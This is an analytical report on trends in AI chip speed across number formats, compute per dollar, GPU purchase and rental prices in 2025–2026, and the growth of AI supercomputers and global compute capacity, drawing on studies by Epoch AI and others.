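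Rubin's ordinary FP32 speed is 130 TFLOP/s, well below the trend. If speeds had kept doubling every 2.3 years from the H100's level, they would have reached about 210 TFLOP/s by mid-2026. Faster FP32 was technically possible, since AMD's MI300X had already reached about 160 TFLOP/s in 2023, but Nvidia chose to put its effort elsewhere.

A number format can also lose most of its speed within one generation. In 2023, 8-bit integers gave the H100 its largest gain over FP32. The B200 still performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, but the B300 performs fewer than 200 trillion. Rubin performs 250 trillion, an eighth of the H100's figure. AI developers had already moved to FP8 and FP4, which serve a similar purpose, so the loss mainly affects users whose software still relies on 8-bit integers.

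### The decline of FP64

FP64 is the clearest case of a number format losing priority to AI. FP64 speed on Nvidia's chips rose almost ninefold from the V100 to the H100, doubling about every 1.7 years, and then fell. The B200 has a little more than half the H100's speed, and the B300 has less than a fiftieth, which makes it slower than the V100 from 2017.

Part of the first drop came from losing the tensor cores' speedup for FP64 matrix arithmetic. According to Exxact's *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, the H100 reaches 34 TFLOP/s on its general-purpose FP64 units and 67 on its tensor cores, while the B200 reaches 37 on either. Programs that never used the tensor cores for FP64 lost no FP64 speed with the B200 but almost all of it with the B300.

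The dense FP4 speed of Nvidia's B300 is 50% higher than the B200's, while its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are unchanged. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that Nvidia reused the transistors from the FP64 units for shorter formats. By contrast, AMD's best GPU in 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64, at about 79 TFLOP/s, and slightly faster in 16-bit arithmetic too.

Much of this fall is missing from the MIT trends because of how the study groups GPUs. It sorts them by whether they have more than eight FP64 cores in each streaming multiprocessor, the block into which Nvidia groups its arithmetic units. Speed doubles every 2.05 years among the GPUs with more than eight. The B300 has too few to be in this group, so the group's trend keeps rising despite the B300's much lower FP64 speed. The 2.05-year figure is accurate for GPUs that Nvidia still equips for FP64, but it overstates the progress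 of Nvidia's flagship GPUs, which were much slower at FP64 in 2025 than in 2022.

Del Sozzo and colleagues expected FP64 progress to weaken further. Rubin, at 33 TFLOP/s, has partly reversed the fall in FP64 speed, but it roughly matches the H100's general-purpose units from four years earlier. If FP64 speed had doubled every 2.05 years, the H100's 67 TFLOP/s would have grown to about 240.

Nvidia's datasheet also lists Rubin at 200 TFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication, which the chip emulates on its tensor cores. This is six times the speed of its built-in FP64 units. A simple FP8 version of the Ozaki scheme would be only 2.7 times as fast as those units, so Nvidia's method presumably skips many of the partial products. If emulation is counted, FP64 speed has tripled since the H100, doubling every 2.4 years, which is not far below the old trend. Other FP64 arithmetic still runs on the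 built-in units, which are no faster than they were in 2022.

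## How much computing a dollar buys, 2019 to 2026

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as in early 2023, a doubling roughly every two years. Published doubling times for performance per dollar range from about 1.5 years to more than five. In 2026, a shortage raised rental prices even for chips released in 2022.

### Estimates from individual GPUs

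The slowest estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that speed per dollar was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. Asya Bergal revisited the question with more data in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020).

Bergal used 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. To exclude one-off bargains, she dropped the cheapest 5% of the data in each ten-day period, then fitted a curve to the best value that remained. FP32 speed per dollar rose at a rate of tenfold every 17 years, or a doubling every 5.1 years. Launch prices gave a faster rate of tenfold every 12.5 years, or a doubling every 3.8 years. Epoch AI later quoted Bergal's result as 4.4 years, about midway between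 the two.

The same study found much faster progress in 16-bit arithmetic. Speed per dollar doubled every three years for ordinary 16-bit operations and every year and a half for the multiply-and-add steps that tensor cores perform. The tensor-core figure covers only about five years and includes the introduction of tensor cores, so it mostly reflects a one-time jump. Epoch AI also noted that the figure was based on nine data points.

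Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for models common in machine-learning research, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 is too wide to show that they improved faster. For the best-value GPU of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three implausible.

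Most of the gap between the doubling times of 2.46 and 5.1 years comes from differences in method. Counting only the GPUs with the most computing per dollar raises Epoch AI's figure to 2.95 years. The closest AI Impacts figure, also based on launch prices, is 3.8 years, or 4.1 if the data start in 2011. Using the prices that shops and resellers charged instead of launch prices adds another year. Those prices were already below launch prices in 2011. For example, the Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but cost $185 that March.

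Baily and colleagues measured the opposite quantity, the price of a unit of speed, and found that it fell by about 24% a year. If a price falls by a fraction $d$ each year, the amount a dollar buys grows by

$$\frac{1}{1-d} - 1$$

A 24% annual fall in the price of a given speed is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in speed per dollar, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The separate figures for speed and price give a slower rate. Speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1% a year, which together give a 24% annual rise in speed per dollar, or a doubling every 3.2 years.

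For Nvidia's datacenter GPUs alone, with tensor cores included, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed grew more than twice as fast, by 51% a year. But they found that launch prices also rose 15% a year, so 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, about what a 24% annual fall in the price of computing implies.

The launch price of each year's best Nvidia GPU rose 23% annually, doubling every 3.4 years, while its 16-bit speed rose 69% annually. Its speed per dollar therefore grew about 38% a year, slightly less than the 41% for all datacenter GPUs.

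| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | FP32, shop and resale prices, 2011–2020 | 15% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts | FP32, launch prices, 2007–2020 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, 470 GPUs | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32, best value each month | 26% | 2.95 years |
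| Baily and colleagues | FP32, all classes of GPU | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit, datacenter GPUs | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit, datacenter GPUs | 41% | 2.0 years |

The 41% figure includes the jump to 16-bit tensor cores, as the MIT group's speed trend does, so it probably overstates the pace between jumps. But the group did not adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would raise its figure by a few percentage points.

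Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved far more slowly. It grew 8% a year in the MIT data, a rate that would double it in about nine years. The price of bandwidth can matter more than the price of arithmetic for text generation, because the chip is often idle until data arrives.

### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

All of these studies count a GPU that sold a few thousand units as heavily as one that sold a million. Epoch AI's 2026 measure instead adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

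$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

Here $i$ runs over 24 chips, and TPP is total processing performance, which adjusts peak speed for the number format. The result equals the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. The last quarter of 2025 works out as follows, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 scores 1:

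| Chip | Spending (billion dollars) | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e (Google) | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32, so the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The same calculation for other quarters shows how unevenly the figure grew:

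| Quarter | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to all twelve quarters and got growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. The results differ because the figure barely moved for a year and a half, climbed steeply, and then began to level off. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to that shape is steeper than one joining its ends.

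Average computing per dollar was also unusually high in the first quarter, because chips in the "other" group, which includes most of Google's TPUs, made up nearly a third of spending and delivered more per dollar than Nvidia's. As H100 sales grew rapidly, the average fell to 0.87 and did not recover until early 2024.

Most of the switch to Blackwell was over by the end of 2025, and performance per dollar rose only about 2.5% in the final quarter. The 49% rate therefore covers one change of GPU generation and the flat period before it. Because the data include only one such change, the interval of 36% to 66% is little help in predicting how often the next ones will come or how large they will be.

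Using TPP as the measure also adds to the growth. A shorter number format usually doesn't raise TPP, because halving the bits only doubles the speed. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, the chip in GB300 systems, runs FP4 about three times as fast as FP8. That raises its TPP by about half over the 8-bit value, and Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 include this gain.

Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit TPP lowers performance per dollar in the last quarter from 2.32 to 1.91. Fitted growth falls from 49% to about 40% a year, and the rate between the first and last quarters falls to 31%. A company that runs its models in FP4 does get the higher performance per dollar. But at 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 has about 12% less peak speed per dollar than the older GB200, based on Epoch AI's prices.

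### Problems with the prices

Nvidia does not normally publish list prices for its best datacenter chips. Large customers and distributors negotiate their own deals, often for customised hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues call a launch price more theoretical than official. They found no reliable price for about a third of the GPUs in their dataset and left those chips out of the per-dollar trends.

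Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. Its price for the combined H100 and H200 line falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Every other chip has a single price throughout, so the series does not reflect later discounts or shortages. The prices cover only the chip and its module, not the servers, networking and building a buyer also needs.

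Prices include the seller's margin, and Nvidia's is high. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would jump without better hardware. Google and Amazon design their own chips and mostly use them internally or rent them out, so Epoch AI prices those chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside customer would have to pay. This difference in pricing explains much of the apparent advantage of the TPU v6e, which scores 5.88 against the GB300's 2.33.

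The mixture of costs and market prices affects the level of Epoch AI's series more than its growth. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance in the last quarter of 2025. Without them, average performance per dollar would have been 2.18. For Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 lines alone, performance per dollar rose from 0.75 in early 2023 to 2.13 at the end of 2025, or 46% a year, compared with 40% for all chips over the same period.

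Peak performance per dollar can also understate what buyers gain. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that, in FP8, its best-tuned GB300 rack generated text about 17 times as fast per GPU as its best-tuned H100 system, although the GB300's peak FP8 speed is only 2.5 times as high. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about $42,000, or 1.6 times as much as an H100, so a dollar of chips bought roughly ten times as much output for this task. The rest of the speedup comes from how the rack links its 72 GPUs and how well the software uses them, so other tasks would gain less.

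### Purchase prices and rents in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, and there is little public evidence on what buyers paid in 2026. *The Architecture of the Future*, from the investor newsletter Temple 8, puts the B200 at $40,000 in late 2025 and predicts that a replacement will cost more a year later because memory is getting more expensive, but the article makes the case for GPU owners. Supply was tight. A Chinese market report from June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), describes waits of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000 GPUs.

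Rental prices give a clearer picture because several companies track them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index that the firm has built since 2023 by surveying buyers and "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm's hourly indexes combine such surveys with posted prices, weighted so that an index doesn't jump just because different offers are available.

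Rents rose for most of 2026:

- By June, the rent of a B200 was going from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour, and that of an H100 on a one-year contract had gone from $1.70 to $2.35, according to 中财网.
- In the month to 7 September, the H100 rose 22% to $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn, as 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported from South Korea.
- On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17–21%, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ*.

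Customers pay less than posted prices, by 22% to 27% in the three comparisons here. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that in April private deals averaged $3.82 an hour for the B200, against a listed $5.24, and $4.03 for the B300, against $5.20. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October one index put H100 transactions at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

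Averages over groups of chips can mislead too. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted rent of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But that group includes the B300, which did not exist in 2024, so part of the rise comes from better chips being added. The group with the H100 and A100 is a fairer comparison, and its median rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median fell only for the oldest chips, from $1.77 to $1.06.

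For renters, the shortage did reverse the trend. When the rent of an H100 goes from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, a dollar buys 28% less computing on the same chip. Moving to a newer chip did not make up the loss. On Ornn in September, the B200 cost $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as the H100, and its dense 16-bit speed is 2.3 times as high, so renters got only about 10% more speed per dollar. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, the closely related GB200 has a 76% advantage over the H100 in speed per dollar. Companies that already owned Blackwell chips kept most of the difference.

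Rents on B300 and GB300 contracts fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to SemiAnalysis data in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply. For most of the year, five-year contracts had taken nearly all new capacity, leaving few GPUs for shorter rentals. Three large blocks of capacity are now reaching the short-term market: more than 600 megawatts from a programme backed by Nvidia, part of a 3-gigawatt build-out by SpaceX, and about 300 megawatts that overseas customers gave up because of new US export rules.

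The one-month fall reversed only part of the year's rise, and other prices were still climbing. Ornn's B200 rent rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which says owners can recover a chip's cost in about nine months. That is plausible, because a B200 rented around the clock at $8.92 an hour earns about $59,000 in nine months, enough to cover a $40,000 chip and some of the equipment around it. 凤凰网 reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, while rents for large, well-connected clusters kept rising. Musk had an interest in both higher and lower rents, because SpaceX rents out GPUs and was also looking for some to rent.

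Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI-generated tokens fell. Better software can explain how both happened. In SemiAnalysis's tests, three software optimisations raised a B300 GPU's output on one language model from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. With that increase, a company could pay twice the rent and still produce each token for much less.

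Past shortages have left the long-term trend in purchase prices largely intact. Cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but AI Impacts found that FP32 speed per dollar rose tenfold every 17 years with the boom included, compared with every 16 years using only earlier data. Whether the trend survives the current shortage depends largely on what Nvidia charges for Rubin, which has about 2.3 times the GB300's TPP. Rubin would provide more TPP per dollar than the GB300 at any price below about $98,000. To match growth of 49% a year, it would have to cost no more than about $54,000, assuming large-scale sales start a year and a half after the GB300's. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so buyers who need that would get better value than from the GB300 only if Rubin cost less than about $68,000.

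### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, often called the biological anchors report, estimated when companies could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. The estimate depended partly on the price of computing, which Cotra assumed would halve roughly every 2.5 years around 2025, so that computing per dollar would grow 32% a year. As Epoch AI quotes the report, she considered this slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years she saw from about 2008 to 2018.

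Epoch AI's 2022 figure of 2.46 years matched Cotra's assumption almost exactly, but it describes GPUs released up to 2021. The spending data are a better test because they cover a period after her forecast. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025, her rate implies a 2.1-fold gain. The actual gain was 2.5-fold, or 2.1-fold if the GB300's extra speed at FP4 is not counted. Her rate was therefore accurate for buyers who kept to 8 or 16 bits and somewhat too slow for those who could use 4. Epoch AI fitted a 1.7-year doubling time to the same data, which makes the forecast look less accurate than it was.

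A longer comparison, from the A100 of 2020 to the GB300 of 2025, gives a similar result. Cotra's rate implies a fourfold gain over that period. On Epoch AI's scale, the A100 scored 0.63 in early 2023 and the GB300 scored 2.33, a 3.7-fold gain. Adjusting the A100's price for inflation from 2020 instead would raise the gain to slightly more than fourfold. If the GB300's extra FP4 speed were also ignored, the gain would fall to about threefold.

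Cotra's forecast was about "effective" computing, meaning what a training run actually gets for its money, which these peak figures don't measure directly. Developers who bought chips in 2025 probably did about as well as she expected if they used them as fully as earlier chips. Those who had to rent in 2026 were paying more each month for the same computing, while she had assumed the price would fall by about 2% a month.

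## The growth of AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to early 2025, the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Chip speed and computing per dollar both grew much more slowly, so companies achieved much of the growth by buying more chips. The trend has held since then. In November 2026, the largest AI site had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, compared with the roughly 1 million that the trend implied.

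### Finding the systems

Pilz and colleagues published the nine-month doubling time in April 2025. No public dataset covered AI supercomputers specifically, so they built one from company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs, Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and automated Google searches. They then searched by hand for each system's chips, owner, location and opening date. The dataset has 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 from earlier years.

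"Trends in AI Supercomputers" defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large AI models. Its chips must be suited to AI, which for less familiar chips means having low-precision number formats, matrix units and fast memory. The system must also have at least 1% of the peak speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time it opens. At the start of 2019 the fastest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, so about 280 V100s were enough to qualify. By March 2025 a system needed about 2,000 H100s.

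A system's speed in the dataset is its number of chips multiplied by the dense peak speed of each chip, which doesn't account for how well the chips work together. Pilz and colleagues started with the 389 systems they were confident were operating, then selected the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they opened. They calculated the 2.5-fold growth rate from a regression on those 57.

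AI supercomputers grew fast enough to keep up with AI training. The performance of the largest company systems, measured in each chip's fastest format among 32, 16 and 8 bits, grew 3.0-fold a year. Developers also made their longest training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these increased the computation available for a training run 4.2-fold a year, matching the growth in computation for the largest models. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, which left capacity for experiments and for serving users.

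### More chips and faster chips

The number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 1.8), and speed per chip also grew 1.6-fold a year (1.5 to 1.7). Few systems had more than 10,000 chips in 2019, but xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, had 200,000 by March 2025.

China's Sunway OceanLight was the first system in the dataset with more than 100,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to include it, because its processors serve mainly as CPUs. They included it because the processors support 16-bit arithmetic and the machine was among the ten fastest of its time.

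Speed per chip in these systems grew faster than the 1.38-fold a year that Epoch AI had found for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues suggest this is because the largest systems use the best chips. The timing of purchases probably contributed too, since Colossus's H100s are about eight times as fast as Summit's V100s, a gain of only 1.4-fold a year over 6.2 years.

Owners switched from one chip generation to the next in steps. The V100 supplied more than 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. The formula used earlier for the jump to tensor cores gives a fitted growth of about 1.5-fold a year if new systems were spread evenly over the period and switched chips at the start of 2021 and in mid-2023. This is faster than the eightfold gain implies because the period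 begins and ends with stretches in which the chip did not change.

### From Summit to Colossus

The speed of the fastest system grew more slowly than the fitted trend of 2.5-fold a year. Summit, the fastest in January 2019, had a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from its V100s (a footnote in the study misprints the exponent as 19). Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, reached 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This was a 57-fold increase, or a doubling about every 13 months. The fitted trend would have produced an increase of about 285-fold.

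Both doubling times can be right because they measure different things. The 13-month figure compares the fastest machine in 2019 with the fastest in 2025. The nine-month figure describes how quickly newly opened top-ten systems grew, and in 2019 most of those were far smaller than Summit. Extrapolating back from Colossus at 2.5-fold a year gives only 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in January 2019, a fifth of Summit's speed. New systems had to close that fivefold gap before they could set records.

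Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the large systems of 2017 and 2018 remained the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset lacks bigger ones. If Summit held the record until the start of 2021, the record speed grew 2.6-fold a year from then until Colossus, close to the fitted rate. The 13-month average doubling time would then combine two years without a new record and four years of doubling about every nine months.

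The measured growth also depends on the number format. Measuring each machine in its fastest AI format, 16-bit for Summit and 8-bit for Colossus, doubles the gain between them and shortens the doubling time for the leading machine's performance to about 11 months.

The nine-month doubling time is the better guide for forecasting as long as AI companies own the largest machines. Summit was a government machine used for many kinds of science, and commercial demand for large AI systems took off only in the early 2020s. But using the nine-month figure to describe the whole period from 2019 overstates how much the record improved.

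### Companies and governments

The fastest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year (90% interval 2.5 to 2.9), while those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold (1.6 to 2.2). Public systems were larger at the start of the period, but by March 2025 the fastest of them, El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

Ownership also shifted from the public sector to companies, which owned less than 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may have been larger, because companies publish less about their machines. Ownership has also become more concentrated within the private sector. Epoch AI estimated that the five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

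Pilz and colleagues compare their trend with growth of 1.45-fold a year for the No. 1 machine on the TOP500, a rate they took from Benhari and colleagues. A footnote misprints the rate as 2.35-fold. The 1.45-fold rate is close to the list's growth since 2013.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" gives two reasons why AI supercomputers grew faster: chips designed for AI improved more quickly, and companies raised their spending more quickly than governments did. Public AI supercomputers help separate the two effects, because they have the same kinds of owners as the TOP500's leading machines but are measured by their 16-bit speed. The difference between the TOP500 leaders' 1.45-fold annual growth and the public AI machines' 1.9-fold growth should mostly reflect chips and number formats. The difference between that 1.9-fold growth and the 2.7-fold growth of company-owned machines should mostly reflect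 company budgets. Measured in doublings per year, budgets account for slightly more than half of the total gap. This split is rough, since some governments also spent more on AI machines.

Company budgets grew because AI began to earn money. Products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers, attracted investment that paid for larger machines. The larger machines made better models possible, which brought in more users and investment. The hardware cost of a leading system almost doubled every year.

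### What the missing systems could change

The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but unevenly. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It also includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

Missing systems distort the growth rate only if the gap in performance between the known and actual top systems changes over time. If the dataset included all the top systems in 2019, but the known ones steadily fell behind to half the performance of the actual top systems by 2025, true growth would be 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If the known systems instead started at half the performance in 2019 and steadily caught up by 2025, true growth would be 2.2-fold a year. Both rates fall outside the published 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7, but are still far above the growth rates of the TOP500 and individual chips.

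A later Epoch AI survey of large data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, supports the end of the trend line. It found that none was larger than Colossus in March 2025. The next largest, a Microsoft site, had about three-quarters of Colossus's capacity.

The country shares also agree reasonably well with another estimate. Pilz and colleagues put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates cover different periods, but their similarity suggests that the missing systems are not concentrated in one country.

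### The largest sites of 2025 and 2026

Extending the trend from Colossus gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits in December 2026, the speed of about a million H100s. The 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of 0.93 to 1.14 million H100s. Carrying Pilz and colleagues' 2030 projection back at the same rate gives about 0.8 million.

Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed at 8 bits. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the ratios between chips would usually be similar in a different number format, so the counts can be used to test a trend in 16-bit speed.

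The table compares the largest known site at each date with the size it would be if growth had continued at 2.5-fold a year from Colossus (now called Colossus 1) in February 2025. The figures up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI's June analysis, and the last figure comes from its database as of late November.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
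| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 274,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 364,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 434,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 544,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 643,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,006,000 |

The record stayed within 10% of the trend through 2025, but by November 2026 it was 47% above it, or about five months ahead. Since February 2025 the record has grown 3.1-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Measured from Summit in January 2019, it has doubled about every 11 months.

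Epoch AI's June analysis also found a seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year, starting from August 2024, based on only about ten records. When Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The older rate of 2.5-fold is inside that range, so the data do not clearly show that growth has sped up. Still, the newer trend has been more accurate so far. It implied about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for late November, close to Colossus 2's actual size.

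Epoch AI usually estimates a site's capacity from its power supply and the efficiency of the chips its owner is likely to use. It expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that would mean a range of 1.1 to 1.9 million, which is still above the trend. This estimate should be more accurate than most, because xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has disclosed the types and numbers of chips at both Colossus sites.

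A bigger uncertainty is whether a site of this size counts as one supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues required a contiguous campus, whereas Epoch AI can count buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if they are not networked together. Owners can also divide a site among customers. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, the AI developer Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. If no user has more than about two-thirds of the site, none has a machine there that exceeds the trend.

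The second-largest site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents and only one listed user. It is almost exactly on the trend, so the nine-month doubling time appears to have held even if Colossus 2 doesn't count as one machine.

Other large sites have grown too. The fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's data had about 62,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, and the fifth-largest in November 2026 had 769,000, a 12-fold increase compared with sevenfold for the largest. Epoch AI has concentrated on finding the biggest sites and may have missed some mid-sized ones from 2025, which would exaggerate the increase. But the original trend described systems entering the top ten, so growth in fifth place is evidence that the trend held for more than one exceptional site.

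Some owners have fallen behind their construction schedules. In June, Epoch AI projected each site's size from construction progress and company plans:

| Site | Main user | Projected by mid-November | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 820,000 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1,000,000 | 770,000 |
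| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft and OpenAI | 740,000 | 769,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | 990,000 | below 769,000 |

Four of the six sites matched or exceeded their projections, while Prometheus and QTS Cedar Rapids fell well short. The record still exceeded its projection because it depends only on the largest site. When several companies are building sites of similar size, a delay at one site affects a forecast of the record less than a forecast for that site.

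In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Colossus 2 stayed at its present size, the nine-month doubling trend would reach that size around the end of April 2027.

China's known sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

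### The world's total capacity

The largest site holds only a few percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the total can grow at a different rate because companies can also build more sites. Epoch AI calculated from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its data centres at the end of 2025. The largest single site in the world then had 470,000.

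In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that world capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is the source of the often-quoted seven-month doubling time. The estimate came from a regression on the capacity of the chips sold in each quarter, not on the total in use. If quarterly sales grow at a constant rate $g$, so that $s(t) = s_0 e^{gt}$, the total sold over time is

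$$S(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} s_0 e^{gu}\,du = \frac{s_0}{g}\,e^{gt}$$

and it grows at the same rate. When sales growth slows, however, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it is still small compared with the new additions.

Sales growth slowed after 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, as H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year, so the seven-month doubling time combines an exceptional year with two slower ones. Quarterly additions now double every nine months.

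The latest direct figure for total capacity fits this change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every 8.7 months. A simple model gives nearly the same result. If sales had grown sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, total capacity would have grown 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026, and its growth would then approach 2.5-fold a year.

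Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Other suppliers were still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its quarterly shipments of computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the largest site in the world contains.

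A doubling time of nine months is also closer to the longer-term record than one of seven. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. The seven-month figure looks more like the pace of the boom's first years than a lasting trend.

These totals count chips that manufacturers have delivered, and owners may need months to install them. The data also leave out some smaller chipmakers and still include retired chips. Retired chips have little effect while the total more than doubles each year, because chips from several years ago make up only a small part of it.

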